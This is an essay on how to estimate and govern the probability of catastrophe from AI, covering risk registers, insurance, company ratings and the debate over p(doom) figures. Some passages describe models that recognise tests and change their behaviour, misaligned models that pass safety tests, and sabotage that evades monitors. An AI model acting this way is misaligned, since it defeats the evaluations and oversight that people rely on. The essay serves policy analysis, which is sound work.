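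Mengesha and colleagues would rather governments ask which abilities they would need in many different crises, such as the legal power to shut down a data center. They point out that an influenza pandemic topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for the spread of Covid-19 by people without symptoms. In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 possible government abilities against a range of AI scenarios. Coordination within and between governments ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. They put little weight on the ranking, since no ability had more than two raters. But the method lets a government start preparing before it has settled how likely each scenario is.

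### RAND and the International AI Safety Report

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of six global hazards over the next 30 years. The resulting report by the research organization RAND, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), gives the following likelihoods for five of the hazards.

| Hazard | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 kilometers wide, with global devastation | Once in about 10 million years |
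| Supervolcanic eruption | Once in about 15,000 years |
| Global warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates from negligible to more than 80% |
| Catastrophe enabled by AI | "Deeply uncertain" |

There is no record of AI disasters comparable to the craters and ash layers that geologists count to estimate how often asteroids strike and volcanoes erupt. Willis and colleagues also doubt that asking experts would help with a risk this new, and say they would have little confidence in any estimate of its probability. For all six hazards they study, they focus on how a disaster could unfold and where someone could interrupt it. They warn that low confidence in an estimate does not mean the probability is low.

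For nuclear war, they reported the range of existing estimates, although it was too wide to be much use. They could have done the same for AI. The range would have been about as wide, but it would have stopped readers from taking "deeply uncertain" to mean "unlikely".

A second RAND study, from 2025, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers found that extinction was possible but extremely difficult to cause, and that disease was a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. The main obstacle to extinction is that some people would survive, since even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive.

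The study did not estimate a probability. "Extremely difficult" describes how much an AI would have to do, including getting control of physical systems and surviving without people to maintain it. The likelihood of that depends on how capable AI becomes. The finding is also a poor guide to lesser disasters, since the same disease would be by far the worst catastrophe in history even if some people survived.

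More than 100 experts wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026, with the backing of about 30 governments. The report gives no probability of its own for loss of control and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. It also says that governments may have to act before the evidence is clear, because waiting could leave them unprepared.

### How insurers price a rare loss

An insurer can use past claims to price cover for ordinary car accidents. For a hurricane that hits a city once in a century, it uses a catastrophe model, which contains thousands of simulated storms, each with a yearly frequency. The model estimates how much damage each storm would do to every insured building and how much of that damage the policies would cover. Multiplying each storm's cost to the insurer by its frequency and adding up the results gives the average yearly loss. A storm that costs the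 insurer $500 million once in 100 years adds $5 million to that average.

Premiums must cover more than the average loss, because the insurer also has to survive a very bad year. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to cover a loss so large that it should happen only once in 200 years. Investors expect a return on this capital, and customers pay for that return through their premiums.

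This works well when customers have accidents at different times. Suppose 10,000 companies use AI, and each has a 1% chance per year of a failure that leads to a $1 million claim. The table compares independent failures with a single fault in a shared system that affects every company at once. It assumes that investors want an 8% return and ignores the insurer's other costs.

| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
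|---|---|---|
| Average yearly claims | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a one-in-200 year | About $126 million | $10 billion |
| Capital needed beyond average claims | About $26 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly premium per company | About $10,200 | About $89,000 |

Each company's own risk is the same in both columns, but the shared fault makes its insurance almost nine times as expensive. Insurers usually limit simultaneous claims by covering disasters that are unlikely to happen in the same year, such as hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan. A fault in a widely used AI model could cause claims in both places on the same day. The insurer would also have to guess how often such a fault occurs, because there are no long-term records to estimate it from.

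Ordinary software has already caused a disaster on a small scale. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, not counting Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion in total, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. The outage later led the British government to add "digital resilience failure" to its risk register.

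Insurers have also published scenarios for much larger losses. In 2023 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, modeled a cyberattack on a major payments system and estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. Insurers can use such a scenario to see which of their policies would pay out together. The attack would not require AI, though AI could make it easier.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude liabilities linked to AI. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion covered "any actual or alleged use" of the technology. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses caused by one AI provider's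 mistake. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

These exclusions are weak evidence that insurers expect a disaster. An insurer might refuse to cover an event with a 0.01% chance of happening each year if the loss could bankrupt it, or if it couldn't tell whether the chance was 0.01% or 1%. Ordinary policies have long excluded war and nuclear accidents for similar reasons. Insurers do cover AI when they can limit the loss. Since 2018, for example, Munich Re has sold insurance against AI systems performing worse than promised. Insurance premiums don't reflect the risk of human extinction, because no one would be alive to make a claim.

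### What "low" means in a company's risk report

AI companies publish their own judgments of risk when they release a model. In 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the later Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic explained the reasoning behind such a rating in a 2025 report on an older model, Claude Opus 4. It judged the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complicated sabotage without getting caught. By this reasoning, a risk rating could rise because a model became better at hiding sabotage, even if its goals were no worse.

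Other companies' ratings measure different things. In OpenAI's safety framework, "High" and "Critical" are levels of dangerous ability, so a model could have a "High" ability but a "low" risk if safeguards keep the risk small.

Intelligence agencies have struggled with words like these for decades. In 1951 American analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. British analysts now use a standard scale that assigns each phrase a range of percentages. An earlier edition of the risk register used this scale to turn judgments about attackers' intentions, their abilities and their targets' weaknesses into a percentage, according to the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology*.

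But the scale's lowest phrase, "remote chance", covers every probability up to about 5%, which is too wide a range to be useful for disasters. Suppose AI companies release 50 models a year, each with a "very low" risk of causing a catastrophe, independent of the others. If "very low" means 0.1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5% a year. If it means 0.001%, the chance is about 0.05%.

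Without a published scale, nobody can turn Anthropic's words into numbers. If the company applied the same standard both times, the change from "very low" to "low" suggests that it considers the newer model riskier, but the increase could be from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 0.1% to 3%. Anthropic could clarify the size of the increase by giving a numerical range with each rating, even a wide one.

The accuracy of a numerical estimate would still depend on the evidence for it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Models also increasingly recognize tests and change their behavior. Suppose a company starts with a 10% probability that its model is misaligned, and the model passes a test that 95% of aligned models pass. If only 10% of misaligned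 models pass, the probability falls to 1.2%, but if 80% of them pass, it falls only to 8.6%.

People also see very little of what the models do inside the companies. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that its staff review at most about 0.0001% of its AI agents' activity, all of it first flagged by automated monitors. A rating that relies on those monitors needs evidence of how much they miss.

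### Limits on tolerable risk

Regulators of other dangerous technologies set numerical limits or goals.

| Activity | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| American nuclear reactor | Serious damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years of operation |
| Airliner | Catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours |
| Major industrial site in Britain | An accident with at least 50 deaths no more than once in 5,000 years |

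The British limit is 0.02% a year, with the same threshold of fifty deaths that LEAP uses. The LEAP experts' figures imply a risk of about 3% a year up to 2031, or 150 times the limit. The two are not directly comparable, because LEAP's event can also be $100 billion in damage with no deaths, and because the limit applies to one site while the forecast covers all AI in the world. If 150 AI systems were each exactly at the British limit, their combined risk would be about 3% a year.

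*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposes that AI companies first decide what probability of a given harm is tolerable, then work out which AI abilities would push the risk above that limit without further safeguards. Because estimates of the risk are so unreliable, the paper recommends that companies base most decisions on the abilities, which are easier to test.

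Critics object that a limit is useless if nobody can measure whether a company meets it. Even the thresholds for models' abilities have this problem. Mengesha and colleagues write that companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. Pistillo and colleagues add that companies report on their use of AI agents voluntarily and by their own metrics, and they propose that the American government develop a common standard.

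Limits on probability are even harder to enforce. In the 2025 survey about epidemics, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk for 2028 at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. A limit of 0.02% would fall between those estimates. Nearly every AI system would pass if a regulator needed just one qualified expert to put its risk below the limit, and almost none would if all the experts had to agree.

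A limit on risk can be useful even when nobody can observe the total risk directly. For airliners, as for reactors, engineers test the parts separately and combine their failure rates, instead of flying a plane for a billion hours before it is sold. A regulator could likewise require an AI company to show how often its monitors miss sabotage that testers have planted, and whether different monitors miss the same cases. However, the measured miss rate would be too low if a model hid its sabotage less carefully in the test than it would in a real attempt.

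## Whether such probabilities can be justified

A legal limit on risk is workable only if someone can defend a figure for that risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think nobody can do so for human extinction caused by AI. They made their case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A forecaster can persuade a sceptic with comparable past cases, a theory that yields the number, or a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is available for extinction caused by AI, so governments should not base policy on the published figures.

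They don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and they don't mind academics or companies making such forecasts. Their claim is about the evidence that exists now, so better evidence could overturn it.

Narayanan and Kapoor published a long essay on AI safety in September 2026, when Hubinger's 10% figure was in the news, but did not respond to the figure directly, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026). They don't seem to have dropped their argument, because their index of essays, *At a glance*, still listed the 2024 piece as foundational that month. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the journalist Amanda Shendruk applies the argument to Hubinger's figure, which she calls "a hunch with a percent sign". She also misstates his deadline as 2030.

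### Comparable cases

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a perfect set of comparable cases. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, but that is good enough for setting prices. Comparable cases are harder to choose for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could be compared with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

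This is right about the whole event, since there is no record of how often superintelligent machines escape control, but it is too strong about the event's parts. A forecaster can look up how often governments tightened their rules after an industrial disaster, or how often companies skipped known precautions because a competitor was ahead. Each of these histories is relevant to one step of an argument like Carlsmith's.

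Suppose a disaster needs three steps, and history suggests that two of them each have a chance between 40% and 60%. The third has no precedent, and its chance could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. Multiplying the low figures gives a total chance of 0.016%, and multiplying the high ones gives 18%. If the historical ranges are right, the total cannot exceed 36% (0.6 × 0.6) even if the third step is certain, which rules out an estimate like 90% for this route. But history sets no lower limit, and the range is still too wide to show whether a government should spend a little or a great deal.

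### A theory that yields the number

Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids without having seen a catastrophic impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. The frequency of impacts at least that big gives the probability of a catastrophe.

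AI risk depends on technology and government decisions, which don't follow physical laws the way asteroids do. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method much shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address loss of control.

*AI Survival Stories* (2026), a philosophy paper, sorts the ways humanity could survive into four kinds. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Doom requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that those before it have failed, the probability of doom is about 6%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about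 66%.

A list like this lets two people find out which barrier they disagree about. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly urges people to examine the actual routes to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the figures. But the four stories provide only the structure of an estimate, whereas the theory of asteroids also provides the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore still applies, because someone has to guess whether a ban would fail half the time or nine times in ten.

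### Demonstrated skill

A good record might justify trusting a forecaster who cannot explain an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who has predicted elections very accurately and then predicts, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The person's record is no reason to believe this, because it doesn't show any ability to predict alien landings.

They add that nobody can tell from ordinary records whether someone exaggerates very small risks. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never gives less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, it would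 take about a hundred million. So many forecasts are needed because only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and the two forecasts for such an event differ so little that the effect on the total score is hard to detect among the scores for all the other events.

These enormous numbers come from mixing rare events with common ones. A test made up entirely of rare events could be far smaller. If one forecaster gives each of 500 unrelated events a 0.01% chance and a second gives each a 1% chance, the probability that none happens is 95% if the first is right and 0.7% if the second is. Such a test can therefore detect exaggeration of small risks. The problem with the aliens is more serious, because a good score on 500 rare floods and bankruptcies would be little evidence of how well someone can forecast extinction from AI.

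Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. But this is hardly a distortion, because a government facing many unrelated risks, half at 0.01% and half at 1%, should plan for about 0.5% of them to happen.

Near-term tests can help justify such probabilities, but only partly. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasters who accurately predict AI milestones can show skill at predicting later ones. That skill matters because the danger depends partly on when powerful AI arrives, but it doesn't help much in predicting what happens afterwards. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to their beliefs about long-range risk.

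Critics of the figures sometimes rely on track records themselves. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz writes that predictions about AI are "all over the place because we are clueless", but she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, as The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports. If one group is probably closer, someone has at least a little evidence about the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly concede that if anyone's estimates deserve some weight, the superforecasters' do.

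### Whether a government can do without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that the figures are too unstable to guide policy comes from the 2022 tournament. After months of debate, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on a graph. These answers differ by at least a factor of 100.

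Their conclusion also depends on their view that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, an official who limits the release of AI models must be able to explain why to the companies and users who lose by it, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not an explanation. Because they require this justification only from people who want restrictions, they leave aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the risk.

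One reply is that every decision about a risk implies something about its probability. Suppose a rule would cost $20 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost $20 trillion. Halving a probability p saves 0.5 × p × $20 trillion a year on average, which exceeds the rule's cost if p is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule is acting as if the chance were below 0.2%, unless it doubts that the rule would work or objects to it on other grounds.

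This reply shows that refusing to think about likelihood is not a neutral position, but it doesn't show that the published figures are any good. The official only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 0.2%, and she may have better reasons for her judgment than a survey median.

Another reply is that declining to give a number often amounts to giving zero. This is logically wrong, because someone can decline to estimate a risk and still take it seriously. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable" but also says it would be unwise to dismiss people's fears. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan counts existential threats among the valid things to worry about and says he is glad that people study them. The reply is more convincing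 as a description of how offices work. When officials rank risks by likelihood and impact, they can't rank a risk that has no estimated likelihood, and money tends to go to the risks they can rank.

A reader of the 2024 essay asked whether uncertainty doesn't weaken both sides' claims. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. That is also a claim about the probability of extinction, and it has no more past cases behind it than Hubinger's figure. They promised to argue for it in later essays, but the 2024 argument alone supports neither side. The political premise can also be used by both sides. Véliz points out that the people who bear most of the risk from AI do not make the decisions, and they could also demand a justification.

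A different reader objected that policy depends on how much an action would change the risk, which a single figure for p(doom) doesn't show, however accurate it is. Suppose an asteroid is certain to hit the Earth unless a space mission deflects it, and the mission has a 99.9% chance of success. The probability of disaster is only 0.1%, but it would be a terrible mistake to cancel the mission because the risk is so low. It is clear what doing nothing would mean in the case of an asteroid, but not in the case of AI, because companies make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of making them useful. Probabilities can still be useful here, contrary to the reader's conclusion, because forecasters can estimate the risk with and without a particular safeguard, as the Delphi experts did. But they have to describe each case precisely.

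### The argument applied to local disasters

Each premise is weaker for an accident that kills fifty people. Past cases include car crashes, software outages and industrial accidents, although incident records are a poor measure of how often AI causes harm. Models of cyberattacks can draw on some data. Forecasters can build up a record, because several questions about such events will have answers by 2031. LEAP's estimate is 62% by 2050, so the difficulty with very small risks doesn't arise.

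Narayanan and Kapoor's own reasoning therefore allows these forecasts, because they support predicting AI's economic and social effects when the outcome is unambiguous. That condition is hard to meet for local disasters, because people disagree about when AI counts as the cause. The forecasts are also much better grounded for disasters that resemble past software failures, such as a faulty update to a fleet of robotaxis, than for those that don't, such as a group of agents cutting off a city's water supply. This difference doesn't depend on how many people die.

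Global catastrophes are more like extinction in this respect, because estimating their probability requires most of the same guesses about future AI systems.

### Better and worse methods

In a 2020 paper in *Futures*, Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed ten methods of quantifying existential hazards, including individual opinions, surveys, prediction markets, fault trees and large scientific models. They compared the methods on rigor, handling of uncertainty, usability for researchers with few resources, and value for policy and communication. They found that no method was best for every purpose. They mainly complained that people studying existential risk kept repeating figures from poor applications of a method when better ones were available.

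Seth Baum, who helped build the 2017 fault tree for an AI catastrophe, replied in the same journal. He observed that the easiest methods tend to give the worst results, so better estimates generally take more analysis. He also thought the review needed a clearer account of severity, including cases in which a civilization could survive either of two disasters but not both.

Baum's other point, which bears directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, was that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability, and that analysts should start from the decisions people face. If a safeguard is cheap and useful for other reasons, its backers can argue for it without estimating the probability of extinction. If one budget has to cover both AI and pandemics, whoever divides it has to compare the two risks, even if only roughly.

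Beard, Rowe, Fox and Baum all treat bad estimates as a reason to improve the methods. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that improvement is possible with so little evidence. Experience with epidemics suggests that whether the methods can be improved depends on the part of the problem. Active Site's laboratory trial led many forecasters to revise their estimates, but nobody has designed a similar trial for whether a superintelligent system would try to take over.

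### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a careful calculation can contain a mistake, and for very small probabilities the chance of a mistake can matter more than the result. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained why in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which used the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as its main example. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument about it is sound, then

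P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an argument concludes that the risk is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1%. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.99 × 0.000001, or just under one in a million. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The total risk is about one in ten thousand, roughly a hundred times the argument's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

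Such flaws do happen. In 1954 American physicists expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released about 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

The formula seriously challenges the lowest forecasts about AI. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million. A forecaster with a 1% chance of having reasoned badly can defend that figure only if the risk would still be below one in ten thousand were her reasoning wrong.

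Flaws in an argument can also make an estimate too high. Say an argument puts the probability of an AI takeover at 50%, but has a 40% chance of being flawed. If the probability would be 2% were the argument flawed, the total is 30.8% (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 2%). Correcting for possible flaws moves an estimate toward what the person would believe without the argument. For a one-in-a-million risk, this almost always raises the estimate, because it can hardly go lower. An estimate of 5%, like Carlsmith's original one, could move either way.

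The formula's weak point is that it needs an estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, which the argument cannot provide. In the first example, changing this estimate from 1% to 0.01% lowers the total risk from about one in ten thousand to about two in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that the chance of error often dominates the assessment of unlikely disasters. They infer that anyone who follows his advice must end up guessing, because no model can estimate the risk in the case where the model is wrong. That is true, but the formula still limits the guess by showing which very low figures an imperfect argument is too weak to support.

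### Ranges instead of a single number

Someone who finds 5% too precise could give a range, such as 0.01% to 10%. In the theory of imprecise probabilities, the range represents a set of probabilities that all fit the evidence, none of which is treated as the best. The person then calculates the expected loss from each action at every probability in the set.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a government can choose one of three policies. It can do nothing. It can spend $5 billion on better defenses for computer networks, which would prevent $8 billion of ordinary cybercrime and lower the chance of catastrophe by a fifth. Or it can halt the development of new models, which would cost $300 billion and lower the chance by four-fifths. The table shows the expected cost of each policy in billions of dollars. All the figures are invented.

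| Chance of catastrophe with no action | Do nothing | Better defenses | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | −2.2 | 300.2 |
| 1% | 100 | 77 | 320 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 797 | 500 |

Better defenses beat doing nothing at every probability, including zero, so the government can adopt them without settling the argument about AI. The halt beats better defenses only if the chance is above about 5%, which is within the range. A forecasting method that convincingly showed the chance to be below 5% would settle that choice, even if it could not distinguish 0.01% from 4%.

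Without such evidence, the answer depends on the rule for choosing. A government that wants to minimize its highest expected cost should halt, since that cost would be $500 billion, compared with $797 billion for better defenses. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret, meaning how much more its choice could be expected to cost than the best choice at the same probability, should pick better defenses. Its largest regret would be $297 billion, compared with about $302 billion for the halt. Using a range of probabilities therefore still requires judgment to choose the rule, and the two ends of the range also have to be justified.

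The philosopher Adam Elga described a further difficulty with imprecise probabilities in 2010. Suppose one bet wins $15 if an event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and a second bet wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But a person who gives the event a probability range of 10% to 80% could reject each bet, because each loses money on average at some probabilities in that range. Defenders of imprecise probabilities can answer that she should consider the two bets together, though people don't always face real choices at the same time.

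Forecasters can also keep the single number and describe how firm it is. Narayanan and Kapoor point to work by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who want analysts to report the quality of the evidence, how far reasonable people differ, and how much new information might change the estimate. The evidence behind the figures for extinction caused by AI is weak, and reasonable people differ widely about them. If this risk and a better understood one were both put at 5%, a reader could not see that difference from the numbers alone.

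The two sides of the policy debate agree on many inexpensive measures. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), they called for holding companies liable for what their AI agents do and for investing in ways to control those agents. The essay *Radical Optionality* starts from deep uncertainty about AI and warns that delay has risks of its own. LawAI's case for keeping options open explicitly assumes a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years, so even this approach needs a rough judgment of likelihood.

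The probability of disaster matters mainly for policies that impose heavy burdens. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that a policy needs a stronger justification the more it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. A halt on new models would do at least the first two. Its supporters would have to show that the risk is above some threshold. Opponents who claim that a halt would make extinction more likely would have to defend a probability too.
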